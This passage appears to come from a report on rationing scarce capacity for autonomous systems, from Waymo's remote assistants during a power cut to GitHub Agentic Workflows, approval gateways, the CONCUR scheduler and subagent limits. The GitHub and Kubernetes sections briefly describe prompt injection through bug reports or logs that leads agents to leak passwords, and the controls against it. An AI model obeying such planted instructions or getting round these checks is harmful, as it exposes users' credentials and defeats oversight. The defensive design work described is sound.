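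This solution takes the least effort when it works. In the example, marking the area could bring each car back to one request an hour, so ten assistants would again be enough. One decision about the area replaces thousands of decisions about single junctions, much as reviewers could answer fifty identical approval requests together.

Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. In December, such an alert might have given Waymo most of the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension to respond. But staff still have to act on an alert, and in the example half the fleet has stopped within five minutes. An alert based on the first dark lights, at noon, would have come much earlier, though perhaps too early to justify suspending a service that was still running well.

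Removing the confirmation step also removes a check that Waymo introduced as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where cars had to follow the officer instead of treating the junction as a four-way stop. If the software misreads such a junction, a person may no longer be there to correct it.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much safety the check provided. Markey asked companies how often an assistant's input changed a car's plan, but Waymo kept its figure confidential. Assistants also make mistakes. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

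Marking an area also helps only with problems that someone has prepared for. An earthquake might knock out traffic lights, block roads and bring down power lines, and the cars could then send many kinds of requests that no rule covers yet. Koopman told Cyprus Mail that regulators should require proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake.

### Adding assistants

More assistants could answer any kind of question, including unexpected ones. But in the example, the company would need about 89 instead of ten to give cars the same chance of an immediate answer during the surge. On an ordinary day, those 89 would be busy only 9% of the time.

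A shared pool reduces this problem when the trouble affects only one city, since assistants who normally serve Phoenix or Los Angeles can help with San Francisco, but it can make cars in the other cities wait longer. Even Waymo's whole pool is small compared with its San Francisco fleet. If all 829 cars had sent a request at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 assistants would have taken about six minutes to answer them. This is a worst case, because the 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time, although a car that got its answer could soon have reached another unlit traffic light and needed help again.

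Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. On-call staff would cost less than keeping 79 extra assistants at their desks, but they would need time to log in. They would also need training beforehand, since Waymo certifies assistants separately for each type of request.

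At the March hearing, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many extra staff there were, according to KQED. SFCTA reports that the company declined to disclose its ratio of assistants to cars or to say when it would have more capacity. It is therefore unclear how large a surge Waymo could now handle.

A 2024 California law required robotaxi companies, by 1 July 2026, to run a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. The time limit applies only to these calls, so a company could comply and still leave its cars waiting for help. But the law does give companies a reason to have different people answer the phone line and the cars' requests.

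### Taking cars off the road

A company can instead limit the number of cars to what its assistants can handle. Ten assistants could serve about 100 cars at the higher request rate, so the company in the example would have to take 900 off the road. It would lose nearly all of its business for the hour, but nobody would need to know in advance what the cars will find difficult.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, says in its own letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, offers fewer robotaxis, brings in more assistants or moves requests to another centre. This is a form of admission control in which the limit tightens as the assistants, the scarce resource, get busier. The letter gives neither the utilisation level at which Zoox acts nor any results.

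The timing of a limit matters more for cars than for most software agents. An operator can refuse to start another coding agent without affecting the ones already running. A robotaxi company that stops accepting passengers still has cars on the street, and they may meet several traffic lights without power on the way back to the depot. In December, Waymo started returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge, because of power cuts at its own facilities.

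### Stopping somewhere safe

A driverless vehicle can also be designed to get out of the way if nobody answers its request. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, told Markey that a lorry whose request goes unanswered for any reason carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This works much like a default-deny rule, where an unanswered request counts as refused, except that the vehicle also moves out of traffic.

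When Waymo's cars lose their connection, they too keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. In December, however, a car could have a working connection but stay where it was because every assistant was busy. Treating a long wait like a lost connection seems an obvious improvement. Neither the letter nor the filing gives a time after which a car stops waiting for an answer.

A safe stop is valuable as a last resort behind the other measures because it keeps cars from blocking the street even when the company has misjudged its staffing and missed the warning signs. But it leaves passengers short of their destination, and it works only if there is somewhere to stop. A car waiting at a junction for permission to cross may have to cross it to reach the kerb. In heavy traffic, hundreds of cars could also run out of kerb space.

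### Two later tests

On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were again part of severe congestion in San Francisco, during the holiday celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards on driverless cars during major events and emergencies. Crowds and closed roads can trap cars no matter how many assistants are free, so the congestion alone does not show that the changes made after December failed.

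Waymo had a chance to act earlier when a storm hit on 18 November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down on a flooded street. Reducing the fleet left fewer cars that could get stuck, but it is much easier to prepare for a forecast storm than for a substation fire.

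## Rationing write access: GitHub Agentic Workflows

A coding agent that pauses to wait for an answer can hold up a repository. GitHub Agentic Workflows largely avoids this by not giving the agent write access. The agent reads the repository, decides what should change and records its proposals. After it finishes, a separate job with write permission carries out a limited number of those proposals.

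GitHub (2026) released Agentic Workflows as a public preview on 11 June. Users write instructions in plain language, for example to sort new bug reports or find out why a test failed. GitHub's software turns the instructions into a workflow for GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs.

The main reason for the separation is security. Agents read text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in a bug report. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how an agent misled this way could search its machine for passwords and publish them in a comment. A read-only agent can still be misled, but it can't change the repository directly.

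### One run from trigger to comment

Suppose a project has a workflow that reads each new issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) and posts a comment. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describe what happens when somebody opens an issue.

1. GitHub checks whether that person may start the workflow and cleans the text, for instance by removing links to unapproved sites.
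2. The agent starts in an isolated container. It can read the repository, and a firewall restricts which websites it can reach.
3. To post a comment, the agent sends a request to a program called the gateway. The gateway checks the request's format, adds it to a file and reports success, although nothing has appeared on GitHub yet.
4. After the agent finishes, a second AI agent searches the file for leaked passwords and malicious code. If it finds any, the run ends without changing anything.
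5. A job with write permission counts the proposals of each type, removes unsafe content and checks that they concern a permitted repository. It then posts the comment, with a link to the run that produced it.

The count in the last step is strict. If a workflow allows three new issues and the agent proposes four, the specification requires the job to reject all four instead of creating the first three. The agent has already finished, so it can't shorten its list. This can waste a whole run, but it also prevents an agent that has gone wrong and exceeded the limit from creating any issues.

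The second AI agent is a weaker safeguard than the separation of permissions, since by default it uses the same AI engine as the first and may miss the same problems. Users can also bypass the separation by giving an agent direct write permission, though GitHub recommends that agents propose code changes as pull requests for a person to review.

### The limits and their defaults

An AI engine is the coding program that runs the agent, such as Copilot, Claude or Codex. The defaults below come from GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, *Concurrency Control* and *Safe Outputs*.

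| Limit | Default |
|---|---|
| Runs of one workflow on the same issue, pull request or branch | One at a time |
| Agents on the same AI engine | One at a time, across all workflows |
| Time for the agent | 20 minutes |
| Time for other jobs, including the one that writes | Six hours |
| New issues, pull requests and comments per run | One of each |
| Labels added per run | Three |
| Tasks assigned to other agents per run | One |
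| Other workflows started per run | One |
| Delay between assignments to agents | Ten seconds |
| Delay between starting other workflows | Five seconds |
| Manual review before the system writes | Off |
| Runs per user | No limit unless the author sets one |
| New runs triggered by the system's own posts | None |

*Safe Outputs* lists a limit of three other workflows per run instead of one, probably because that page is older. Workflow authors can change most of these numbers, but they can't turn off the delays. The delays mainly spread out bursts, since a ten-second delay would still allow 360 assignments an hour.

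GitHub explains the cap of one assignment with the example of an agent that starts three others, each of which starts three more. At that rate, the fifth generation would add 243 agents. With the cap, each generation adds only one, although the chain could still continue indefinitely.

The rule about the system's own posts prevents another kind of loop. Without it, a workflow that replies to every new comment would also reply to its own replies. But the rule covers only posts from GitHub's built-in account. If a workflow posts a comment through a GitHub App, which has a separate identity, the comment can trigger the same workflow again, and the new run could then cancel the one that posted it. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), a March release prevented this cancellation by putting runs triggered by the app in a separate group.

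A workflow's author can limit each user to between one and ten runs in a period of up to three hours. People with write access are exempt by default, as they are from Apache DataFusion's limit on open pull requests.

The output caps apply to each run, so they don't limit the daily total. If each run takes six minutes, one engine can complete ten runs and open ten pull requests an hour. If each pull request takes 20 minutes to review, keeping up would require more than three full-time reviewers. The specification acknowledges that an agent could repeatedly create the permitted maximum, and it recommends monitoring and quotas. It also argues that manual approval gates create bottlenecks. In GitHub's design, the agent's run doesn't wait for approval, but its pull requests still have to wait for a reviewer.

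### Which runs wait and which GitHub cancels

GitHub enforces both one-at-a-time limits with concurrency groups. Only one job or run in a group can be active, and a new one either waits or replaces it. When somebody adds a commit to a pull request, GitHub cancels the run in progress because its result would apply to outdated code. Runs that start from an issue, a schedule or a direct change to a branch wait for the active run to finish.

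Until May 2026, only one run could wait in each group, and a newer run replaced the waiting one. This works well for publishing a website, where the newest version includes the earlier changes, but poorly for bug reports, where each run does different work. If 50 people opened issues within a few minutes, the first issue's agent would run, the last would wait, and GitHub would cancel the 48 in between.

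GitHub (2026) then added an option that lets up to 100 jobs or runs wait. GitHub cancels any beyond that number, according to its *Control the concurrency of workflows and jobs*. Ordinary GitHub Actions still lets only one run wait by default, but recent versions of Agentic Workflows select the longer queue automatically. All fifty agents would now run, but at six minutes each, the last would start almost five hours after the first.

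The job that writes has no such limit by default, so jobs from different runs can write at the same time. An author worried about duplicate issues can put these jobs in one group, where they run one at a time. One stalled job could then block the others for up to six hours, so a shorter time limit would be sensible.

### Locks, slots and leases

A concurrency group is a form of lock, which lets one holder use a tool at a time. A lock suits tools where simultaneous changes would conflict, such as a shared configuration file. Other tools can serve several agents at once, and a fixed number of slots is enough to protect them. If a database has five slots and each job takes six minutes, agents can complete 50 jobs an hour.

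With either method, an agent that crashes may never give its place back. If it held a lock, the other agents would wait until an operator noticed. A lease solves this by giving access for a fixed time. If an agent takes a ten-minute lease and crashes after four minutes, the tool is idle for six minutes and then available again. An agent that crashes at a random moment during its lease wastes half of it on average.

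Shorter leases waste less time, but they're more likely to expire while a slow agent is still working. A common solution is to let the holder renew its lease. Renewal should depend on progress, because otherwise a background process might keep renewing a stuck agent's lease.

A stalled agent may also resume after its lease has expired. Suppose agent A takes a ten-minute lease at 10:00, reads a configuration file and stalls. Agent B gets the lease at 10:10 and changes the file at 10:12. At 10:13, A resumes without detecting the delay and saves its older version over B's change. Only one agent held the lease at a time, but the tool still accepted their writes in the wrong order.

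The tool can prevent this by checking the lease when it receives the write. If the lease comes with a temporary password that stops working at 10:10, A's write fails. The system can also number the leases and have agents send the number, called a fencing token, with every write. If A has lease 7 and B has lease 8, the tool rejects any write under lease 7 once it has received one under lease 8. Asking agents to check the time themselves is less reliable, since an agent can stall between the check and the write.

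HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores and issues passwords and other credentials, combines leases with a fixed number of slots. *Enforce lease count quotas* describes a limit on how many leases may exist at once. When Vault reaches the limit, it refuses new leases until one expires, somebody revokes one or an operator changes the limit. New installations of the paid version have a default limit of 300,000, which is far too high to ration a particular tool. HashiCorp intends this default to stop a faulty program from creating leases endlessly.

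Operators can set a tighter limit for a single path in Vault, such as the one that issues passwords for a production database. Suppose they allow five one-hour leases at a time. The database can serve only five agents an hour if each keeps its lease for the full hour, but 50 if each gives it up after six minutes. A lease quota therefore lets many more agents get access when each returns its lease as soon as it finishes.

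### Approving one exact action

Approvals can also outlast the situation they were meant for. Suppose an agent asks to run six copies of a program, and an engineer approves its use of the tool that sets the number of copies. If the approval covers any use of the tool, the agent could then set the number to zero, which would shut the program down.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. A gateway holds the agent's request and shows the reviewing engineer the requester, the reason, the exact settings and a preview of the change. It ties the approval to a hash of the tool and its settings, a short code that almost certainly changes if either of them does. An approval to run six copies of a program therefore doesn't match a request to run zero.

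The approval also expires, because an action can become wrong even when its settings stay the same. In Podala Narasimha's example, an online checkout is producing errors, so an agent proposes restarting it and an engineer agrees. If the restart happened forty minutes later, the hash would still match, but the checkout might have recovered, and customers would lose service for no reason. The proposal doesn't give a length for the approval window, which would have to depend on how quickly the system changes.

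Matching the hash would not stop an agent from repeating the same restart before the approval expires. To prevent that, the gateway would also have to mark each approval as used. The proposal separately guards against repetition by limiting how many changes an agent can make to the same object and passing the problem to a person after several failed attempts. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, since they need no attacker.

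Kubernetes then checks the request again and can reject it even if the gateway allowed it. Under the proposed rules, agents may never delete a running program or reduce it to zero copies. A tired engineer could still approve an unwise restart, but a careless approval alone could not delete the checkout.

Podala Narasimha has not tested the design. The paper describes four scenarios, including a malicious instruction hidden in a log and an agent that keeps restarting a program, with the control that should stop each one. It gives no figures for how many attacks get through or how much delay the controls add. Podala Narasimha suggests experiments that include counting approvals per incident and measuring how long people take to answer approval requests. The small experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports showing reviewers the exact details, but it did not test the hash or the expiry.

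The evidence for GitHub's limits isn't much better. Its announcement quotes customers who say agents save them many hours, but gives no figures on how often runs reach a limit or what harm the limits have prevented.

### Holding a slot while a person decides

If an action needs both an approval and a lock, it is usually better for the agent to get the approval, take the lock, and then check that nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a deployment takes one minute and its approval takes ten. An agent that takes the lock before asking for approval holds it for 11 minutes, so the tool can handle only five or six deployments an hour instead of 60.

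Sometimes a job has to keep its lock while it waits for a person. In *Option to hold queue concurrency during waitpoints*, a user of Trigger.dev, a service for running background jobs, asks for a setting that does this. The user wants only one review per supplier at a time, and releasing the lock would let a second one start. Holding the lock does relatively little harm here, because each supplier has its own and a slow review delays only that supplier's work.

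GitHub's optional review gate comes after the agent has finished. While a person decides on the agent's proposals, the AI engine is free for another agent, and the first agent can't change what it proposed.

### Urgent work, priority and starvation

A small number of slots protects a tool but can hold up urgent work. GitHub generally starts the jobs in a group in the order they began waiting. If a report of a serious security flaw arrives just after the fifty ordinary issues, its agent waits about five hours.

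One solution is to sort waiting jobs into priority classes. The *job groups* documentation for bunqueue, a small job-queue project, describes a system in which each job can have a numbered priority, with 0 as the highest. The system can also refuse new jobs when too many are already waiting.

The effect on waits is easy to calculate for a tool with one slot, if jobs arrive at random and their lengths follow the exponential distribution used earlier. Urgent jobs go ahead of routine ones but don't interrupt a job that has already started. The average waits are

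urgent wait = R ÷ (1 − u)

routine wait = R ÷ ((1 − u) × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the tool's utilisation, u is the share of the tool's time spent on urgent jobs, and R is the average time until the current job finishes, counted as zero when the tool is free. If nine jobs arrive each hour and take six minutes on average, ρ is 0.9 and R is 0.9 × 6, or 5.4 minutes. Without priorities, jobs would wait 54 minutes on average.

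| Urgent jobs an hour | Routine jobs an hour | Average urgent wait | Average routine wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 5 | 4 | 11 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 8 | 1 | 27 minutes | 4 hours 30 minutes |

With two urgent jobs an hour, priority cuts the wait for urgent jobs by 47 minutes and adds only about 14 minutes to the wait for routine jobs. With eight urgent jobs an hour, the one remaining routine job waits four and a half hours, although the tool has no more work than before. If ten urgent jobs arrived each hour, they would use all the tool's time and routine jobs might never run, which is called starvation.

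The table also shows that if owners set their own priorities and call most jobs urgent, the urgent jobs slow down too. Giving each owner a small allowance of urgent jobs would be a reasonable way to discourage this.

Raising a job's priority as it waits also prevents starvation. For example, a routine job could count as urgent after two hours. However, this makes urgent jobs wait longer when the backlog is long. If work keeps arriving faster than the tool can handle it, most jobs will eventually count as urgent and the order will be close to first come, first served again.

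Reserved slots keep some capacity free for urgent work. Suppose a tool has five slots, each job takes six minutes, and two urgent jobs arrive each hour. Without a reservation, the tool can also handle up to 48 routine jobs an hour. If one slot accepts only urgent jobs, it is idle about 80% of the time, and the other four can handle up to 40 routine jobs an hour. That is eight fewer, but an urgent job can usually start at once. Reserving another slot for routine work would guarantee capacity for ten routine jobs an hour, however many urgent ones arrived.

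If there is only one slot, reserving it would shut out all other work. GitHub lets workflow authors change the concurrency group for an AI engine, so a project could put its security workflow in a separate group. The security agent would no longer wait behind the fifty ordinary issues, but two agents could then use the engine at once.

Vault's limit on leases doesn't apply to root tokens, the credentials with the widest powers, so an operator can still log in and repair the system when every lease is taken. An exemption like this is useful only if ordinary agents can't use it. Agents with root tokens could exceed the lease limit and would have far more access than most tasks need.

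## Limits that adjust to load: the CONCUR scheduler

Most of the limits so far have been fixed numbers, such as three open pull requests or the 48 agents that the staffing formula allows. A fixed limit works well if each agent uses about the same amount of a resource throughout. But the longer an agent runs, the more memory the language model needs for it. *CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that raises and lowers the number of active agents depending on how well this memory is working. The paper appeared as a preprint in January and later at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

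### How agents push each other out of memory

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. The key-value cache stores the model's calculations for earlier tokens in the processor's memory, so the model doesn't have to repeat them for each new token. An agent's history grows with every step and takes up more space in the cache.

When the cache is full, the software that runs the model normally deletes whatever has gone unused the longest, which is often the history of an agent waiting for a test or a web search to finish. When the result arrives, the model has to process that agent's whole history again. The recalculated history also needs space, so the software deletes another agent's history, and the cycle, known as thrashing, soon repeats with that agent.

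In *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets*, Sida He (2026) found that with a history of 130,000 tokens, a short answer takes about 1.7 seconds if the history is still in the cache and 6.8 seconds if it isn't. Caching can also fail abruptly as the number of conversations grows. When the model worked through 28 long conversations in turn, all of them stayed in the cache, but with 32, none did, because the software deleted each one to make room for others before the model came back to it.

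Chen and colleagues recorded a run with the model DeepSeek-V3 in which thrashing took up over 90% of the time and repeated calculations took up 49.1% of the total. The cache was 80% to 100% full throughout, so it appeared well used even though much of the work was wasted.

A fixed limit works poorly here because the right number of agents changes during a run. Suppose a cache holds a million tokens, and each agent's history grows from 10,000 tokens to 50,000. A hundred agents fit at the start but only 20 at the end. A limit of 20 would leave 80% of the cache empty at first, and a limit of 100 would cause thrashing later.

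### Adding two agents or halving the number

CONCUR uses a rule that computers follow to share the internet, called additive increase, multiplicative decrease. A computer sends data a little faster as long as the data arrives, and cuts its speed sharply when some gets lost. In CONCUR, the rule sets a window, which is the number of agents that may be active.

1. An agent that is ready for its next step sends its request to a controller instead of directly to the model.
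2. If the window has room, the controller admits the agent. Otherwise, it pauses the agent and keeps its work.
3. An admitted agent keeps its place while its tools run, so that new agents don't push its history out of the cache.
4. The controller measures how full the cache is and the hit rate, which is the share of the needed history that is still there.
5. If the cache is less than 20% full, the controller adds two to the window. If the cache is more than 50% full and the hit rate is below 20%, it halves the window. In all other cases, the window stays the same.
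6. If the window has shrunk, the controller pauses some agents, but only between steps. It resumes them when there is room.

The following example starts with a window of 20. The measurements are invented, but the thresholds are CONCUR's own.

| Check | Cache in use | Hit rate | Change | New window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 90% | Add two | 22 |
| 2 | 40% | 85% | None | 22 |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | None | 22 |
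| 4 | 90% | 15% | Halve | 11 |
| 5 | 45% | 50% | None | 11 |
| 6 | 18% | 80% | Add two | 13 |

At the third check, the cache is fairly full but still holds most of the agents' history, so the controller doesn't pause any of them. At the fourth, it pauses half of them. The window would then need six increases to get above 22 again. This caution makes sense because thrashing forces the system to process histories again, and the computation this takes grows roughly with the square of a history's length.

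The controller pauses whole agents because an agent takes up memory even when it isn't sending requests. Limiting simultaneous requests instead can make matters worse, because an agent with a long history may wait so long that the software deletes that history from memory, and the model then has to process it all again.

### How much time CONCUR saved

Chen and colleagues compared CONCUR with three setups of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The first had no added limit, the second had a fixed cap on requests, and the third used HiCache, which moves histories into the computer's ordinary memory instead of deleting them. The table gives the seconds each took to finish the same batch of agent tasks.

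| Model and set-up | SGLang | With request cap | With HiCache | With CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 256 agents, 8 processors | 1,480 | 2,049 | 976 | 362 |
| Qwen3-32B, 256 agents, 4 processors | 2,213 | 1,089 | 1,678 | 757 |
| Qwen3-32B, 256 agents, 2 processors | 2,527 | 1,383 | 1,112 | 846 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 agents, 16 processors | 873 | 861 | 2,559 | 521 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32 agents, 16 processors | 1,226 | 1,367 | 2,277 | 1,018 |
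| DeepSeek-V3, 40 agents, 16 processors | 3,877 | 2,903 | 2,320 | 2,043 |

CONCUR was the fastest in every case. Its largest gain, 4.09 times the speed of plain SGLang, is the figure in the paper's summary. It was between 1.1 and 2.7 times as fast as the fastest alternative in each case. The request cap was slower than no cap in two of the six cases. HiCache kept over 96% of the needed history available for DeepSeek-V3, but moving it back and forth took so long that HiCache was slower than plain SGLang in two of the three DeepSeek cases.

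Chen and colleagues also tried fixed limits of 30, 32, 64 and 128 agents with Qwen3-32B on two processors. Runs with these limits took 1.5 to 2.9 times as long as runs with CONCUR, and the researchers concluded that fixed limits are brittle.

CONCUR's performance also depends heavily on its thresholds. On eight processors, the batch took 362 seconds with the chosen lower threshold of 20% and upper threshold of 50%. When the lower threshold was 10%, the controller rarely added agents, and the batch took 2,894 seconds. When the upper threshold was 80%, it took 1,898 seconds. Both runs were slower than the run with no controller, which took 1,480 seconds. The same thresholds worked for both models, but an operator with different tasks would have to check them again.

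### A fixed limit that did better

Sida He tested a similar controller on simulated fleets of robots, each guided by a language model. Without a limit, 20 robots together completed about 2.4 requests a second, but 32 completed only 0.6. The adaptive controller raised the 32-robot rate to about 1.3, while a fixed limit of 16 active robots raised it to more than 2.2.

The controller failed because its measure of memory use included running requests but left out the stored histories of waiting robots. Memory therefore seemed to have room to spare during thrashing, and the controller never reduced the number of robots in 80 decisions. This was Sida He's own version of the method, not the original program, so the result doesn't contradict the gains in the table. But anyone who installs such a controller could easily make the same mistake.

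The two studies probably also disagree about fixed limits because work arrives differently in each. In CONCUR's batches, the agents start together and their histories grow together, so the right limit falls as the run goes on. In the robot fleet, a robot that finishes one task immediately starts another, so the fleet always has a mix of short and long histories and the right limit changes less. With 48 robots, every fixed limit Sida He tried between 12 and 24 achieved at least 85% of the best result, though most of these figures come from a single run.

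A fixed limit still needs a long test. In six half-hour runs with 24 robots and no limit, thrashing began after 8, 16, 18 and 20 minutes in four runs and did not occur in the other two. A five-minute test would have made 24 robots look safe.

Other designs change what the limit counts. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) limits how many requests may start in each scheduling cycle. In its simulation, a fixed limit of five eliminated all 2,232 deletions from the cache and increased the work completed by 28.3%. *KAIROS* (2026) limits the total length of all active histories, so an agent with a long history uses more of the limit than a new one. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't measure its cache, so *HiveMind* (2026) applies CONCUR's kind of rule to response times, with a default target of two seconds.

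### Why the rule fails with people

The fifty-agent company could try the same approach with its reviewers, admitting more agents when the reviewers have spare time and pausing some when the reviewers fall behind. The difficulty is finding a measurement as reliable as the hit rate.

Suppose the company uses CONCUR's thresholds but measures how busy its six reviewers are. At first, the 100 requests an hour from its 50 agents keep them busy 83% of the time. Then the reviewers stop reading and approve each request in 30 seconds. They can now answer 720 an hour, so they are busy only 14% of the time. Since this is below 20%, the controller adds agents two at a time until there are 72. The careless approvals have led it to add more agents than the reviewers can handle properly, since careful review of the requests from 72 agents would take 120% of their time.

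Queue length is misleading in the same way, since the queue may be short when reviewers have enough time or when they clear requests without reading them.

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer that depends on queue age, time per review, the share of planted errors caught and the override rate (how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposed). When the load exceeds the maximum, an organisation can slow the system down, add reviewers or pause low-priority agents.

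Most of these measures are ambiguous on their own. Reviews may get shorter because the reviewer has gained experience, and the override rate may fall because the agents have improved. Planted errors are more informative because somebody knows the right answer in advance. Shorter reviews give the company little reason to worry if reviewers still catch the planted errors. If reviewers catch fewer, the company should reduce their load even if the queue is empty.

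Reid and colleagues suggest using two kinds of test cases, constructed requests that are clearly wrong and real requests from the past. People judge the past requests with plenty of time, and their judgments are compared with what reviewers decide under a normal workload. Past requests are more realistic, but careful judgments take time and may still be wrong. With either kind, the software must block the planted action even if a reviewer approves it.

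Such tests take little of reviewers' time, but they need days to give a reliable result. If the company plants ten errors a day and each takes three minutes to review, they use about 1% of its reviewers' time. Reviewers who normally catch 80% of errors would catch eight on an average day, but could catch anywhere from six to ten by chance, so one day's result can't reliably distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%. Fifty tests over a week would usually be enough, but a controller that adjusts the limit once a week can't respond to a busy afternoon.

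The tests may also make reviewers look better than they are, because planting errors makes errors more common, which helps reviewers stay alert. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors.

People also recover more slowly than computers. In one of Sida He's tests, the hit rate recovered within about six minutes of removing the extra agents. A tired reviewer might need a long break. Turan's fatigue model includes no recovery during a session.

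For these reasons, an adaptive limit for reviewers seems safer if it can only reduce the number of agents. The company could keep 48 as its maximum, pause low-priority agents as soon as items have waited too long in the queue, and lower the maximum when reviewers catch fewer planted errors. It would raise the maximum again only after several good weeks, and never just because the queue was short. Reid and colleagues give no figure for the maximum load and no results from an organisation that has tried their measures, so each company would have to find its own maximum.

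### Agents that limit themselves

Instead of setting a central limit, a company could tell its agents that capacity is scarce and let each decide when to hold back. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested this in a simple game in February.

Three or four agents share a resource that can serve one or two of them at a time. In each round, every agent decides whether to request it, without communicating with the others. The agents know the group's size, the resource's capacity, and how many agents requested it in recent rounds. An agent wins a point if it requests the resource and the number of requests is within capacity, or if it holds back and the requests exceed capacity. Otherwise, it loses a point.

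Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds. Their main comparison had four agents and a resource with a capacity of two. The larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. If each agent had flipped a coin to decide whether to make a request, three or four of them would have made one in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, an overload rate of 31.25%.

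The comparison with coin flips is somewhat unfair because the rules reward agents for making requests more than half the time. If the other three agents flip coins, an agent wins half the time by making a request and only one time in eight by holding back. Agents pursuing their own score would make more requests until both choices were equally likely to win. This happens when each makes a request about 65% of the time, which overloads the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this overload rate, so their result looks more like ordinary self-interest than a failure specific to language models. The larger models did worse than self-interest alone would predict, but the experiments also differed in the agents' instructions and in how much randomness was added to their choices, so the gap between large and small models may have causes other than size.

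Instructions strongly affected how often agents overloaded the resource. In games with three agents and a capacity of one, agents told to be cautious overloaded it in 25.0% of rounds, close to the 25.9% expected if each agent requested it at random with a probability of one in three. Agents told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89.0% of rounds. But most of the cautious agents across the experiments fell into a group that seldom made requests. Agents in this group had a longest streak without the resource of 73.5 rounds on average, and three of them never got it in 100 rounds.

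These models are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of nine agents one last chance to complete a job on either of two servers. One server could handle six jobs and the other could handle two, so the group could complete eight. After they all saw evidence that the larger server was working again, nearly all the agents running GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 chose it. They completed about six jobs and left the smaller server idle. In a separate test, the Haiku agents made the same choice even after learning that nine of them were competing.

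The agents crowded together because they had the same information and tended to make the same decision. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number without saying what it was for, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.25, but Haiku still sent every job to the larger server. With a rule assigning each number to a server, Haiku's agents did spread out, and both models completed about 7.5 jobs on average. A central scheduler could have completed all eight every time.

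Whether more capable agents make the problem worse depends on how scarce the resource is. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar game with seven very small models. Agents that learned from experience caused more overload than random choice when the resource could serve fewer than about half of them, but almost no overload when it could serve most of them. A company with scarce reviewers is in the first situation, where agents' self-restraint is least reliable.

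These games leave out much of what happens in a real company. The agents can't talk to each other, and they all choose at the same moment. A request beyond capacity fails or counts as an overload, whereas an approval request would wait in a queue. An agent that could check the length of that queue might hold back more sensibly, but none of these experiments tested that. The results are still a good reason not to rely on the agents' restraint alone, especially when many of them run the same model. In the game with three agents and one place, a central queue could have given each agent a turn every third round without overloading the resource.

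## Agents that start other agents: the limits in Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw

The groups in those games had a fixed number of agents. In many products, an agent can start subagents, so a session that a person opens may contain dozens of agents within hours. In March, Willison (2026) listed seven coding products that support subagents. Developers use subagents to work on several parts of a task at once, or to keep a long search out of the main agent's history.

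The companies behind these products set default limits on subagents instead of relying on the agents' own restraint. The defaults limit how many subagents may run and their spawn depth, which is the number of generations between a subagent and the session a person started. These limits differ among OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps.

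### The documented limits

The Codex defaults below come from OpenAI's *Subagents*. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* covers the helpers that the agent starts during a conversation, and *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* covers workflows, in which the agent writes a script that starts many subagents. The OpenClaw figures come from OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* and *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. The table also includes a feature that OpenAI offers to developers who build their own agents. The publishers revise these pages without dating them, so the second column gives a date when each figure was online.

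| Feature | Online on | Subagents at once | Maximum depth | Total over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17 June 2026 | 6 open threads | 1 | None given |
| OpenAI's multi-agent feature | 22 November 2026 | 3 in the whole tree | No limit | No limit |
| Claude Code subagents | 23 November 2026 | 20 per session | 3 | No limit |
| Claude Code workflows | 25 October 2026 | 16 per run | None given | 1,000 per run |
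| OpenClaw subagents | 25 October 2026 | 5 per parent | 5 | None given |
| OpenClaw swarms | 25 October 2026 | 32 per group | None given | 200 per group |

Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw all count depth from the agent that the person talks to, which is at depth 0. Codex allows one generation of subagents below that agent, Claude Code allows three, and OpenClaw allows five. At the maximum depth, Claude Code and OpenClaw normally remove the tool that starts subagents, so an agent there has to do the work itself.

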